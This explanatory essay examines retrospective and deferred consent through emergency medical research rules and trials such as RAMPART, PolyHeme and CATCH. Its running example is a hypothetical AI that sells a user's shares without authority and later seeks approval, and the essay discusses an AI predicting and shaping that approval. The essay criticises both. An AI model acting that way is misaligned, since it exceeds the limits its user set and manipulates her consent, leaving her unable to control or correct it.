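# When a powerful AI may act on people first and seek their consent afterward

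## What does it mean to act on someone first and ask afterward?

Retrospective consent, which philosophers also call subsequent consent, is agreement that a person gives, or that someone asks her for, after an act has happened. A person gives prior consent before an act, while she understands it and is free to refuse. Medicine and psychology normally require prior consent, but doctors treat unconscious patients, emergency researchers enrol people who cannot answer, and some psychologists deceive volunteers and explain later. An AI intervention is an act by an AI system that changes a person's body, mind, property or circumstances, and it can also happen before anyone asks for that person's consent.

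The standard medical case is a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors ordinarily need permission for a transfusion, but she cannot give it, and nobody can find a surrogate, a person with the legal right to decide for her. The doctors go ahead, and when she wakes, they tell her what they did and ask whether she agrees to further treatment. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) begins with such a patient and gives the natural defence of her doctors, that she would surely have said yes if she had been conscious.

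For example, an AI system might look after a woman's email, calendar and savings. She has let it watch her investments but has never told it to trade. One afternoon, while she is awake, well and at her desk, the system sells her largest holding because it expects the investment to do badly. That evening it messages her to explain the sale and ask whether she approves.

She may well approve, and the forecast may even have been right. But unlike the patient, she could have answered at two in the afternoon, and the money was hers to manage, well or badly. In Enoch's example, a daughter worried about her father's health refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but if he insists, the salt in his dinner is his business, even if he would have chosen otherwise under other conditions. Enoch calls this interest in having the last say "sovereignty" and separates it from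 a person's interest in living by her own deep commitments. Doctors can respect an unconscious patient's commitments as best they know them, but a conscious adult can decide for herself.

Even someone who is awake and competent may lack a fact that there is no time to give them. In another of Enoch's examples, loosely based on one in John Stuart Mill, a walker is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unstable. A bystander sees the danger but does not speak his language, and finding an interpreter would take too long, so the bystander holds him back by force. An AI system that freezes a payment seconds before it reaches a fraudster is more like this bystander than like the system that sold the shares.

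The doctors are also asking only about care that is still to come, so they are seeking prior consent to the rest of the treatment. The message about the shares is a request for the woman to approve something already finished.

### What consent does and when it counts

A traveller who is late for a flight asks to borrow a neighbour's car, and the neighbour agrees. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) uses a case like this to show what consent changes. Before the neighbour agreed, the traveller had a duty not to take the car. By agreeing, the neighbour waives a right and lifts that duty, so taking the car no longer wrongs him. Enoch quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd as saying that consent turns "a theft into a gift, and a trespass into a dinner party". Even with consent, taking the car might still be wrong for another reason, for instance if the trip is trivial and the neighbour's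 family needs the car that week.

Renzo argues that people have the power to consent because it lets them run their own lives. Without it, a surgeon who operated or a neighbour who came in to water the plants would wrong the person involved, even if that person wanted it done. Consent, he adds, protects whoever acts, who has a strong interest in knowing which duties he owes before he risks breaching them. Anyone who acts first and asks later gives up that protection.

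Philosophers disagree about whether a silent decision is enough for consent or whether the person must communicate it. The dispute matters for any system that infers willingness from a person's data. Even if silent consent counts, the person must actually have decided to waive her right, and being disposed to agree if asked is not the same as having decided.

Consent also has to be valid. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, "informed consent" is shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Capacity means that she can understand and weigh the choice. Information means that she has heard what matters and understood it, which is harder to secure than a signature. According to an earlier version of the entry, many research participants do not understand that they might receive a placebo, or that a trial aims to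 produce knowledge and not necessarily to benefit them medically.

Consent that is free from pressure can't be coerced. Philosophers usually define coercion as threatening to make someone much worse off than she is now, or ought to be, unless she agrees. Medical practice is stricter. If a doctor invites her own patient into a study she runs, and he has good reason to fear that declining will harm his care, the norm is to treat his consent as invalid even though she never threatened him. Someone who relies on an AI system for income or medical care could be in much the same position when it asks whether she minds what it did.

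There must also be a real chance to refuse. When a capable adult refuses a substantial intervention and no third party is in severe danger, the intervention is impermissible, even if it would help her and even if she had agreed several times before changing her mind. A refusal after the act can only stop whatever is still going on, reverse what is reversible and perhaps provide grounds for a compensation claim. The woman can buy her shares back, possibly at a loss, but the patient cannot undo the transfusion.

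These conditions apply more strictly to some interventions than to others. When a nurse draws blood, a patient who holds out an arm has usually given enough consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for stricter consent grows with the risk and impact of an intervention, the controversy over the values involved, the privacy of the body part, and how "conflicted and unsupervised" the practitioner is. By that standard, an AI system needs little permission to move a meeting but a great deal to change a prescription. It needs more if it works unsupervised for a company with its own stake in the outcome.

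### Kinds of later approval

"She was fine with it afterward" can describe several things, one of which is retrospective consent. Chwang (2009) gives an everyday example in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*. A graduate student cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's in his dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish to see the draft cited, but he did not mind, and he said so. He thinks not minding is the core of all consent, before or after the act, and that a person shows it by giving up any claim to compensation. He is in the minority who think consent given afterward can make the earlier act permissible.

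Gratitude is being glad that the act happened. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river. Neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be delighted with the result and still demand payment for the soaked belongings. Someone can also consent to a friend's choice of restaurant while wishing they were going elsewhere. So a reply of "thank you, that saved me a fortune" would not show that the woman had consented to the sale of her shares.

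To forgive someone is to stop holding an act against them while still judging that it was wrong. A man forgives a friend for reading his diary, for example, when he lets go of his anger but still thinks she shouldn't have read it. A justified act leaves nothing to forgive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* gives the example of a stranger in a market who steps on a shopper's foot to warn him of a pickpocket. Once the shopper understands why, he has no wrong to forgive. Chwang considers the idea that retrospective consent is forgiveness. That is hard to reconcile with his main claim, because a person who forgives concedes that the act was wrong, and he wants later consent to show that it was permissible.

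Hypothetical consent is what a person would have agreed to if someone could have asked. A passenger who gently shakes a sleeping stranger awake at the last stop relies on it. The stranger doesn't actually agree, before or after, and may wake up furious.

Deferred consent is a practice in clinical trials in which researchers begin the treatment and later ask the patient whether she will stay in the trial and whether they may use her data. A choir director does something similar when he starts recording before the singers have settled and then asks them whether they want to go on and whether he may keep the tape. Much of what he asks concerns the future, and a singer who says no can leave and have him erase her part.

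After a study, researchers debrief participants by telling them what was done to them and why. If friends lure a man to his surprise party with a false story and then explain the story, they have debriefed him. He has nothing to accept or decline, because they haven't asked him for anything.

Ratification is the legal term for approving an act afterward, and its meaning is stricter than that of approval in everyday speech. For example, if a flatmate orders a sofa in a tenant's name without asking, and the tenant learns the price and tells the shop that she will pay, she has ratified the order. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of US law, defines ratification as affirming another person's earlier act, which gives the act the same effect as if that person had had actual authority. In *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues*, the California Supreme Court held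 that a person can ratify even a forgery, which frees the forger from liability to that person.

Because so much follows from approving an act afterward, courts require the person to know a good deal about it. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model instruction for US federal courts in the western states, calls for a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The person must also be approving a specific act. DeMott's *Ratification* describes a Colorado client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a client protection fund. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment, but the court would not accept that without further facts.

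DeMott also points out that people sometimes ratify only because refusing would leave them worse off. The woman with the shares could be in that position if the price has risen by evening. Her yes would then show that she is making the best of the sale rather than agreeing to it.

### Why research came to require asking first

In December 1946 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg began trying 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, for murder and torture in medical experiments on concentration camp inmates. The defence lawyers argued that the good of the state comes before that of the individual, and that other countries did the same, citing American malaria experiments on prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts how a prosecution witness, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, weakened the prosecution's case by agreeing that the American experiments were wrong. The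 prosecution then had to explain when risky research on people is permissible. Its next expert, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, admitted under cross-examination that no written principles for such research had existed before December 1946, when the American Medical Association adopted some for the trial.

The judges convicted 16 of the defendants and set out ten principles of their own, which became *The Nuremberg Code*. It begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have legal capacity and free power of choice, and must learn the purpose, methods and hazards of the experiment before accepting. The ninth principle lets the subject end the experiment. Shuster explains that the judges went beyond the ethics of the Hippocratic Oath because research subjects need a way to protect themselves. A patient can trust her doctor to aim at her good, but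 a researcher's primary aim is to test a hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that serves its developer's purposes as well as its user's.

Taken literally, the Nuremberg Code forbids all research on unconscious people. It also makes checking the quality of consent a personal duty that no experimenter may delegate with impunity, which seems to rule out leaving the job to a machine. According to Shuster, no nation had adopted the whole Code as law fifty years after it was written, though its consent requirement had spread everywhere. That requirement now has exceptions. The American Medical Association's *Research on Emergency Medical Interventions* (2022) accepts experimental treatment without prior consent in some life-threatening situations, under special safeguards, and a US regulation allows the same in certain emergency trials.

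Consent is one check on research involving people. Another is an independent review board, known in the United States as an IRB, which must approve the research before it starts. The eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, part of the US federal regulations, requires the board to establish that the researchers have minimised the risks, that those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, that the selection of participants is fair, and that the researchers will seek consent to the extent the rules require. Where appropriate, the board also looks for safety monitoring and protection of privacy. People vulnerable to coercion, such as prisoners, need additional safeguards. The board should consider effects on the people in the study, but not the long-range effects of applying the findings, for example on public policy.

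### What makes an AI powerful in this sense

For questions of consent, an AI is powerful if it can act before anyone could ask the people affected, can predict how they will react, and can influence their reactions. It doesn't have to outperform humans at everything. Doctors have each of these abilities to a small degree, but the comparison with medicine becomes weaker as an AI's abilities grow.

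Lack of time excuses emergency room doctors who treat patients before asking for consent. The illness imposes that time limit, but an AI system's time limit may come from its designers. Software that trades within a millisecond, for example, leaves no time to ask only because someone built it to trade that quickly.

The more reliably an AI can predict that people will later be glad of what it did, the more tempting it is to treat the prediction as their answer instead of asking them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility of patients refusing interventions even though reliable algorithms or language models predict that "patients like them will be glad to have undergone" them.

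The system can influence the answer that is meant to show whether it should have acted. It picks the hour, the wording and the facts the woman sees when it asks about her shares, and it may have had months to learn what persuades her. Some interventions would also change the beliefs or wishes behind her answer. A system that can both predict and influence her answer could even choose acts that it can later get her to approve. Her agreement would then be very weak evidence that it should have acted.

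Any case of acting first therefore raises two separate questions, which are what justifies the act when it happens and what the later answer adds. The doctors are justified in giving the unconscious patient a transfusion because she could die and they can't ask her, and her reply when she wakes governs what they do next. The sale of the shares had to be justified when it happened, at two in the afternoon, and it is far from clear that anything the woman writes that evening can justify it.

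## When may emergency patients be enrolled in research before anyone consents?

In the United States, researchers may enrol certain patients in some emergencies without anyone's prior consent, under a federal rule called the exception from informed consent (21 CFR 50.24). For example, they may give an unconscious patient an experimental blood product, even though they can't be sure it will help, as a doctor can with an ordinary transfusion. The researchers have to meet a long list of conditions, but they don't need the patient's later agreement.

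From about 1980, some American emergency researchers relied on deferred consent. This practice ended in mid-1993, and *Research Without Consent* (2003) describes a moratorium that stopped most resuscitation research for almost four years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, proposed the exception in 1995 and received about 90 comments. Most supported it, but 16 opposed it, and some objectors cited Nazi Germany and American radiation experiments on people who had not consented. The rule took effect on 1 November 1996.

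In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the FDA refused a trade association's request to recognise deferred consent as a practice with a successful history. It reasoned that a patient who hears about a treatment afterward has "no opportunity to prevent the administration of the test article".

The FDA still wanted the research to resume, because doctors were using many emergency treatments that nobody had properly tested. For example, doctors put breathing tubes into millions of critically ill Americans each year, and 1 to 3 percent of these patients suffer a cardiac arrest or die. Yet for 40 years after the procedure came into use in 1970, no randomized American trial at more than one hospital compared ways of doing it, according to *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* (Casey, Semler and colleagues, 2025).

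### Which patients and which treatments

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the current text of the rule, requires that the patient be in a life-threatening situation, that available treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the trial be necessary to find out whether the new treatment is safe and effective. These requirements stop researchers from enrolling emergency patients just because they can't refuse, or from replacing a treatment that already works well. Death need not be minutes away. A stroke can qualify if treatment can't wait, but a patient who has been in a coma for months does not, because there is time to find her surrogate.

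According to FDA's guidance on the rule, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), even an effective treatment can be "unsatisfactory" because it has bad side effects, works too slowly or is hard to give in an ambulance. A trial of a drug that is merely easier to give could therefore meet this condition, so the other conditions matter more.

Getting consent must also be infeasible, which means that the patient's condition prevents her from consenting, the treatment has to start before a surrogate could consent for her, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. The last requirement keeps a researcher from avoiding a difficult conversation by waiting until the patient is unconscious. For example, if an operation carries a known risk of a severe complication, he may be able to ask patients before surgery whether they would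 join a trial of a treatment for it. If the review board decides that he can, he may enrol only patients who say yes, and not those who never decided.

A patient who is too ill to consent may still be able to refuse. If she is conscious and says no, researchers must respect her refusal. The FDA also said it would not consider a rule that let researchers skip consent where people would refuse if asked.

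Taking part must offer the patient herself a prospect of direct benefit. Animal studies and other evidence must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable given her condition and what standard treatment can do. This requirement protects her from being used purely as a source of knowledge. The FDA's draft rule had required research to be in the subjects' interests, but some commenters pointed out that researchers can't know all of a stranger's interests, so the agency settled for the narrower "prospect of direct benefit".

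Many of these trials assign treatments at random, so a patient may get only standard care, sometimes with a placebo. One critic asked how a patient's emergency could make that assignment necessary. The FDA replied that a patient who receives standard care is no worse off than she would have been without the trial. But that answer doesn't apply to patients in the other group if the trial withholds standard care from them.

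The exception is also unavailable if researchers could practicably run the trial with people who consent. For example, if results from awake stroke patients would also apply to comatose ones, researchers should study the awake patients. One commenter thought this unfair to unconscious patients, who would lose a chance at a promising treatment. The FDA answered that nobody has a right to be in a trial. It ranked the patient's own consent above a surrogate's, and a surrogate's above none.

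### Looking for someone who can say no

Researchers must use scientific evidence to define the therapeutic window, the time within which the treatment must start if it is to work. Within that window they must try to reach the patient's surrogate and, if feasible, ask for consent. If no surrogate is available, they must try to reach another family member and ask whether he objects. A spoken objection is enough to keep the patient out of the study, even if the relative has no legal power to consent for her. Researchers must also report these efforts to the review board, because otherwise they could claim there was no time without having tried to reach anyone.

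Researchers don't have to spend the whole treatment window searching for someone who can consent, since many treatments work less well the longer they are delayed. Some resuscitation devices leave almost no time to search. Some trials let people refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet or carrying a card. The FDA encourages this but leaves the decision to review boards, so whether a person can opt out can depend on where the emergency happens.

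### Who checks the researchers

A review board must approve the trial, and a doctor who is not involved in it must agree that it meets the conditions. Researchers must first consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. This community consultation gives people who resemble the future patients a chance to raise objections the researchers may have missed. Under the FDA's guidance, a community cannot consent for its members, and a board can approve a trial over local objections if it records why.

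Researchers must also tell the public about the trial's plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts. Afterward they must publish the results and describe who took part. If they could hide a failed trial, other researchers might repeat it on more people who can't consent.

An independent data monitoring committee oversees the trial, so that researchers who hope the treatment works are not the only people watching for harm. The sponsor, which is the company or institution running the trial, also needs separate written authorisation from the FDA, even for a drug already on sale. If a review board turns the trial down, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other boards considering it, which makes it harder to look for a more lenient board.

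### What the patient learns afterward

Researchers must tell the patient as soon as feasible that she is in a trial and what it involves. If she still can't understand, they must tell her surrogate or a family member, and then tell her too if she improves. She may leave at any time without penalty or losing benefits she is otherwise entitled to, so researchers can't treat one emergency as permission for months of further study.

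Researchers don't have to ask for the patient's consent, even to keep her in the trial. A review board may want her to sign a form about the rest of the study, but in the FDA's view such a form "would not constitute consent for what had already occurred". She also can't withdraw the data already collected, because the FDA wants a complete record when it judges whether the treatment is safe. Under deferred consent, researchers would ask her both whether she wants to stay in the trial and whether they may keep that data.

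### RAMPART, a trial of seizure treatment

Paramedics traditionally stopped long seizures by giving a drug into a vein, which is difficult when the patient is convulsing. The RAMPART trial tested whether they could inject a similar drug into the thigh instead. UCSF, which took part in the trial, reported in *Improved Emergency Treatment for Prolonged Seizures* (2012) that it ran in 17 US cities from 2009 to 2011 and involved 4,314 paramedics, 79 hospitals and 893 patients.

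It fits the exception well. A seizure that lasts more than five minutes and doesn't stop on its own can cause brain damage or death. The existing treatment worked, but paramedics lost time finding a vein to give it through. Patients couldn't consent during a seizure, and searching for a surrogate would have delayed treatment. Researchers could have found many people with epilepsy in advance, but not the few who would have such a seizure near a participating ambulance. They also couldn't have learned how to treat convulsing patients by studying people who were well enough to consent.

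Every patient also stood to benefit, because doctors already knew that both drugs, midazolam and lorazepam, could stop seizures. Each patient got an injection and an infusion, only one of which contained an active drug, so the paramedics didn't know which treatment they were giving. The researchers consulted the communities beforehand. *The Midazolam RAMPART Study Medical Records Project* explains that they also needed FDA authorisation, because the agency had not approved midazolam for this use.

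According to *RAMPART (Rapid Anticonvulsant Medication Prior to Arrival Trial)* (2011), a description of the design, the trial aimed to show that the injection was at most 10 percent worse than the infusion. The injection turned out to be better. On arrival at the hospital, 73 percent of the patients who got midazolam by injection were free of seizures, compared with 63 percent of those who got lorazepam into a vein. UMEM Educational Pearls (2012), a teaching site for emergency doctors, gives the median times for patients whose seizures stopped on the way. Midazolam took 3.3 minutes to work and lorazepam took 1.6, but paramedics gave midazolam after 1.2 minutes and lorazepam after 4.8.

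The enrolments would have been just as permissible if the injection had failed, because they depended on what the researchers knew when they started.

### PolyHeme and the hospital blood bank

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories, an Illinois company, made from expired human blood. In its final trial, ambulance crews had no blood to give, so they gave patients with dangerously low blood pressure either PolyHeme or a salt solution. This stage looked much like RAMPART. But in the hospital, the patients on PolyHeme kept getting it, up to six units over 12 hours, while the others received blood as soon as they needed it.

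That drew the main criticism. According to the review *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carriers*, a patient is generally entitled to an available standard treatment. Critics argued that once patients reached the hospital, the trial no longer met the requirement that existing treatments be unproven or unsatisfactory. It also became harder to argue that taking part offered the patient a direct benefit. Over 12 hours, researchers would often have had time to find a surrogate.

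*Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, another review, says the researchers chose the 12-hour limit to imitate places where stored blood is unavailable, such as battlefields and remote areas, but the median time to reach a hospital was 26 minutes. This design fit what the researchers hoped to learn, but that doesn't justify treating someone near a blood bank as if she were on a battlefield. The trial's defenders also argued that avoiding stored blood in the first hours might protect patients from organ failure. That would have been a real benefit, though the trial had yet to show it.

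The design also weakened the evidence. Patients given PolyHeme went 14.1 hours on average before a transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours for the others, but the trial had barred them from receiving blood for the first 12 hours. *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023) records that PolyHeme missed its target for deaths within 30 days and that the FDA, which had authorised the trial, rejected PolyHeme in May 2009.

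### The waiver for minimal-risk research

Researchers can avoid most of these conditions if a review board decides that their study poses no more than minimal risk. The board can then waive consent under a separate provision, for which Casey and colleagues list five criteria:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- They use identifiable private information only if the study requires it.
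- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers give participants relevant information afterward, where appropriate.

Under the waiver, patients do not have to be in danger or stand to benefit, and researchers do not have to consult a community. The Department of Health and Human Services has long allowed such waivers for the research it oversees. The FDA said in 2017 that it would not object to them and adopted its own version in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023).

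The waiver is much easier to use than the emergency exception, for which consultation and public disclosure can take up to three years and cost $50,000 at each site. Researchers registered only 41 randomised trials under the exception in its first 20 years, with fewer than 50,000 patients. Randomised trials under the waiver enrolled more than a million patients in 2023.

Casey and colleagues compare two trials by the same research network, both on patients who needed an emergency breathing tube. PREOXI, which compared two ways of giving oxygen beforehand, used the waiver. It enrolled its first patient within six months of finishing its plan, and it enrolled 1,301 people at 24 sites in 19 months on a budget of about $1.5 million. One method halved the risk of dangerously low oxygen. The other trial, RSI, compared two approved anaesthetics, and the FDA recommended the exception. RSI needed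 about $9 million in grants, and more than six years after finishing its plan it had enrolled fewer than half of the 2,364 patients it planned for. Several members of the team work at Vanderbilt University, whose review board approved both trials, and the team wants the easier route to be clearer. But their comparison shows that protecting patients from unwanted research can leave other patients with untested treatments.

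The main dispute is about which risks to count. Putting in an emergency breathing tube is dangerous with or without a trial. If doctors already use two methods and nobody knows which is better, choosing between them at random may add very little risk. On that view, the research is minimal-risk even though the procedure isn't. But draft guidance issued in 2014 by a federal office that oversees research would count the risks of the treatments being compared as risks of the research. The office never finalised the draft, so review boards still disagree.

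### The Hennepin ketamine studies

In a study published in 2016, Cole and colleagues compared ketamine with an older sedative, haloperidol, in 146 severely agitated people treated by paramedics from Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis. The date determined which drug each patient received. Ketamine worked faster, in a median of 5 minutes compared with 17, but 39 percent of the patients who received it were given a breathing tube, compared with 4 percent of those who received haloperidol. The hospital's review board had waived consent on the grounds that the research posed minimal risk.

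A later study compared ketamine with midazolam. The hospital suspended that study in 2018 after newspapers reported that police officers had urged paramedics to sedate people. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained to federal regulators that the studies exposed patients to much more than minimal risk without their consent. The hospital defended the studies by saying that its paramedics already used these drugs and would have sedated the patients anyway.

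That defence would be stronger if paramedics had kept choosing the drug for each patient. Instead, the drug depended on the study's calendar, and one drug led to a breathing tube about ten times as often as the other. The researchers may not have expected such a large difference when the first study began, but they knew about it before the later one. FDA inspectors afterwards criticised the review board's protection of vulnerable patients.

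The emergency exception might not have covered these studies either. Casey and colleagues say acute agitation doesn't qualify, because regulators may not consider it life-threatening or because treatment can be delayed longer than the exception allows. The rules therefore leave a gap for patients who can't give valid consent but may be loudly refusing.

### How consultation works and who gets enrolled

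Community consultation usually means meetings. For the PolyHeme trial, staff at one Denver hospital gave local groups a 20-minute presentation and then took questions, according to *Blood substitute study raises consent questions*. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes the Mayo Clinic's use of four focus groups for a planned trial.

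The RSI researchers held nine town hall meetings in five regions, which 156 people attended. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* reports broad support at every site. Attendees also stressed that researchers should promptly tell patients they had been enrolled. It is hard to know how well 156 people willing to attend a meeting about a medical trial represent everyone who might need a breathing tube.

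Researchers also do not have to show that consultation achieves anything. A 2008 review, *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, found that regulators had never clearly defined the purpose of consultation. The FDA's 2011 guidance lists goals, such as showing respect and giving the review board useful opinions, but it only encourages researchers to check whether they meet them.

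The announcements may not reach the people who end up in the trials. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* covers 93 patients and surrogates from PAMPer, a trial that gave injured patients plasma during air transport. None had heard of the trial through its public disclosure, and none knew that they could have refused enrollment in advance by requesting an opt-out bracelet. Asked later, 8.6 percent, or about eight people, said they would have used one.

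Some groups are also more likely to be enrolled in these trials. *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research* (Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit, 2025) reports, without giving figures, that trauma trials enrol more people from racial and ethnic minorities because severe injuries are often more common in the poorer areas where more of them live. Cost also affects who is enrolled. RSI needed research staff on call day and night, so all six of its sites were large academic hospitals, and the network's smaller and rural hospitals did not take part.

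The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, raised a related problem in its comments on the 1996 rule. Some patients miss out on research because their relatives have no telephone and can't be reached in time, and skipping consent could make access fairer for them. But in communities that distrust research, relatives may be reachable and say no. Skipping consent there would enrol more people against their will. The FDA agreed with the distinction and relied on community consultation, and on asking relatives where feasible, to address the problem. The PAMPer survey suggests that this is weak protection for anyone whose relatives can't be found in time.

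Telling patients afterward can take a while too. *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent* describes a small trial of oestrogen for injured patients with low blood pressure. The researchers notified 47 of the 50 patients or their representatives. Of the other three, one died unidentified and two died with no known contact. Notification took 6.55 days on average and up to 51 days, because the team waited until the patient or family could reasonably understand the information. No one who was notified refused further follow-up.

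## What does deferred consent ask of patients, and how do they answer?

British researchers used deferred consent in CATCH, a trial in children's intensive care that recruited until 2012. They treated children first and asked for consent later. The trial compared three types of central venous catheter, a tube that doctors put into a large vein to give drugs and take blood. One was plain, one was coated with heparin, which prevents clots, and one contained antibiotics. The researchers tested whether the heparin and antibiotic catheters led to fewer bloodstream infections.

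When a child admitted as an emergency needed a catheter, staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned one of the three catheters, and a doctor inserted it. Once the child was stable, usually within 48 hours, a research nurse or doctor explained the trial to the parents and asked for their consent. If the child was having planned surgery, staff asked the parents beforehand (Woolfall, Frith and colleagues, 2015, *How parents and practitioners experience research without prior consent*).

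Parents who agreed let the researchers use the child's existing data, follow the child through routine records and take about 0.5 ml of extra blood whenever a doctor tested for infection. They could prevent all of this by refusing, but the emergency had passed and it was too late to choose a different catheter.

The trial's plan also let staff take the extra blood from emergency patients before asking the parents. Doctors saw little harm in this, but in focus groups with recruiting staff from four hospitals, nurses at three said they had refused to take samples before consent. The trial's managers warned that such refusals could bias the results of other trials. But the emergency justified acting before consent only for the catheter, because delaying it could have been dangerous, while the extra blood could have waited without harm to the child.

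### The rules in Britain and Australia

From 2004, British regulations required a legal representative to consent before an unconscious patient could join a drug trial. This could be a relative or a professional, but Shakur, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, report that hospitals were slow to arrange for professionals to do it. An amendment that took effect in December 2006 let researchers enrol adults in emergencies without prior consent, and in 2008 the law extended this to children. It sets four conditions:

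- The patient needs treatment urgently.
- The trial also requires urgent action.
- Researchers cannot reasonably get consent first.
- An ethics committee, the British equivalent of a review board, has approved the procedure.

Australia's national statement on research ethics requires more, according to Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues (2018), in *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes*. Getting consent first must be impracticable, the research must have merit, the risk must be low, the child must stand to benefit, and there must be no reason to suspect that the parents would refuse. British ethics committees also consider risk and benefit, but the four British conditions don't mention either, or require researchers to consider what the parents would have said.

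*Qualitative evaluation of a deferred consent process in paediatric emergency research* (Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues, 2017), an Australian interview study, explains that if parents refuse consent, the child leaves the trial and the data already collected are removed. Under the US exception, researchers keep those data. The Australian practice gives parents more control but leaves gaps in the results.

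Ethics committees can also disagree about whether a situation counts as an emergency. SafeBoosC-III, a trial in several countries, tested care guided by brain-oxygen monitoring in extremely premature babies. A Danish committee rejected deferred consent for it because parents are not generally incapable of deciding, even just after such a birth. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports that researchers elsewhere enrolled 504 babies this way, and that the parents of 18 refused consent after their babies had already taken part. Parents who had agreed beforehand withdrew 3 of 1,082 babies.

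### Why some researchers avoid the word "consent"

Fost and Robertson described deferred consent in 1980, and people have objected to the name ever since because it suggests that consent to the treatment arrives late, when nobody ever asks for it. Woolfall and colleagues say the consent requirement is "essentially 'waived'", and they note a move towards the term "research without prior consent". Furyk and colleagues suggest naming what parents are deciding, which is whether to continue and whether to allow the use of data. Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2013), in *How experience makes a difference*, cite a stronger charge, that deferred consent is a dishonest way to justify enrolling people without consent.

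That charge is too strong if researchers explain the order of events plainly. Parents who agree to further blood samples are consenting to those samples in advance, and they can refuse them. The name "deferred consent" becomes misleading when someone counts the same signature as permission for the catheter already used. Philosophers disagree about whether later approval could justify the earlier act, but researchers usually don't ask for that approval on a trial's consent form.

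It also matters whether researchers ask for consent or only provide information. In CRASH, a trial of steroids for severe head injuries, an ethics committee waived consent. Doctors told patients and relatives about the trial as soon as they could, but relatives who objected had to say so themselves. Shakur and colleagues report that only one of the 10,008 patients had to leave, at a relative's request. In CATCH, staff asked parents for consent, and about 15 percent of the families they approached refused. The trials also differed in many other ways.

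Some Canadian researchers now favour informing people and letting them opt out. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* cites an earlier study that enrolled more than 500 patients this way without issues from families. But people may stay silent because they don't mind, didn't understand the notice or have more urgent worries. An AI system that reported what it had done and counted silence as approval would have the same problem.

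### How parents answered in CATCH

Parents were more likely to agree when staff asked them afterward. In *Deferred Consent for Randomized Controlled Trials in Emergency Care Settings* (Harron, Woolfall and colleagues, 2015), 84 percent of families approached after an emergency gave deferred consent (984 of 1,178), compared with 69 percent of families who agreed when asked before planned surgery (441 of 641).

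This doesn't show that parents prefer to be asked afterward, because the two groups had children in different situations and were answering different questions. Before surgery, parents decided whether their child's catheter would be chosen at random. Parents asked after an emergency had less left to refuse, because the catheter had already been chosen that way. One mother called the decision one of the easiest she made in those 48 hours, and another parent said it took about ten minutes.

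Woolfall and colleagues also surveyed 275 parents, including 157 whom staff had approached after an emergency. None said they were dissatisfied with the consent process, and 92 percent of the emergency group agreed that the decision had been their own. But only 36 percent of eligible families took part, and only eight parents in the emergency group had refused to join CATCH. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the parents most likely to object.

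In interviews with 20 families, about half of the parents who recalled their first reaction to deferred consent said they had been surprised or shocked. They accepted it once staff explained that there had been no time to ask and that hospitals already used all three catheters. One mother whose child had planned surgery said that acting first "takes away your power as a parent to make that decision". Staff reported no such negative reactions, so parents may have kept them from the people treating their children.

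Some parents had agreed without understanding what had happened. One father thought the catheter was for urine. A bereaved mother who had consented was shocked when the interviewer explained that her son had entered the trial before anyone asked her. Asking later gives people more time to understand, but it doesn't ensure that they do.

Timing affected the answers too. A nurse approached one family while staff were moving their child from the ambulance bed to the intensive care bed, and the family declined immediately. They said later that they would probably have agreed at a better time. Someone visited another mother about the trial just after doctors had told her they thought her son was brain dead. If timing can change the answer, whoever decides when to ask has some control over it.

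The children themselves had little say. Of the 1,485 children whose data the trial used, 274 were old enough for a meaningful conversation about taking part, but researchers received only three forms recording a child's agreement. Staff said many children were drowsy, on ventilators or had developmental delays, and there was little time before they went home.

### The deaths that missing answers hide

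Some of the children died before anyone could ask their parents for consent. The ethics committee let doctors choose when to approach these families but still expected them to seek consent. Two hospitals decided not to pursue bereaved parents by telephone, and one doctor sometimes didn't send the letter. This was humane, but it meant the trial lost data on children who had died.

Harron and colleagues compared the deaths among 1,298 emergency patients whose families staff had an opportunity to approach:

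| | Children | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent obtained | 984 | 93 | 9.5% |
| No consent | 314 | 58 | 18.5% |
| All | 1,298 | 151 | 11.6% |

Counting only the children with consent would have put the death rate at 9.5 percent instead of 11.6, almost a fifth too low. It would have left out 24 percent of the children but 38 percent of the deaths. Of the 314 families who hadn't consented, most had refused, 17 never replied, and staff didn't approach roughly 120.

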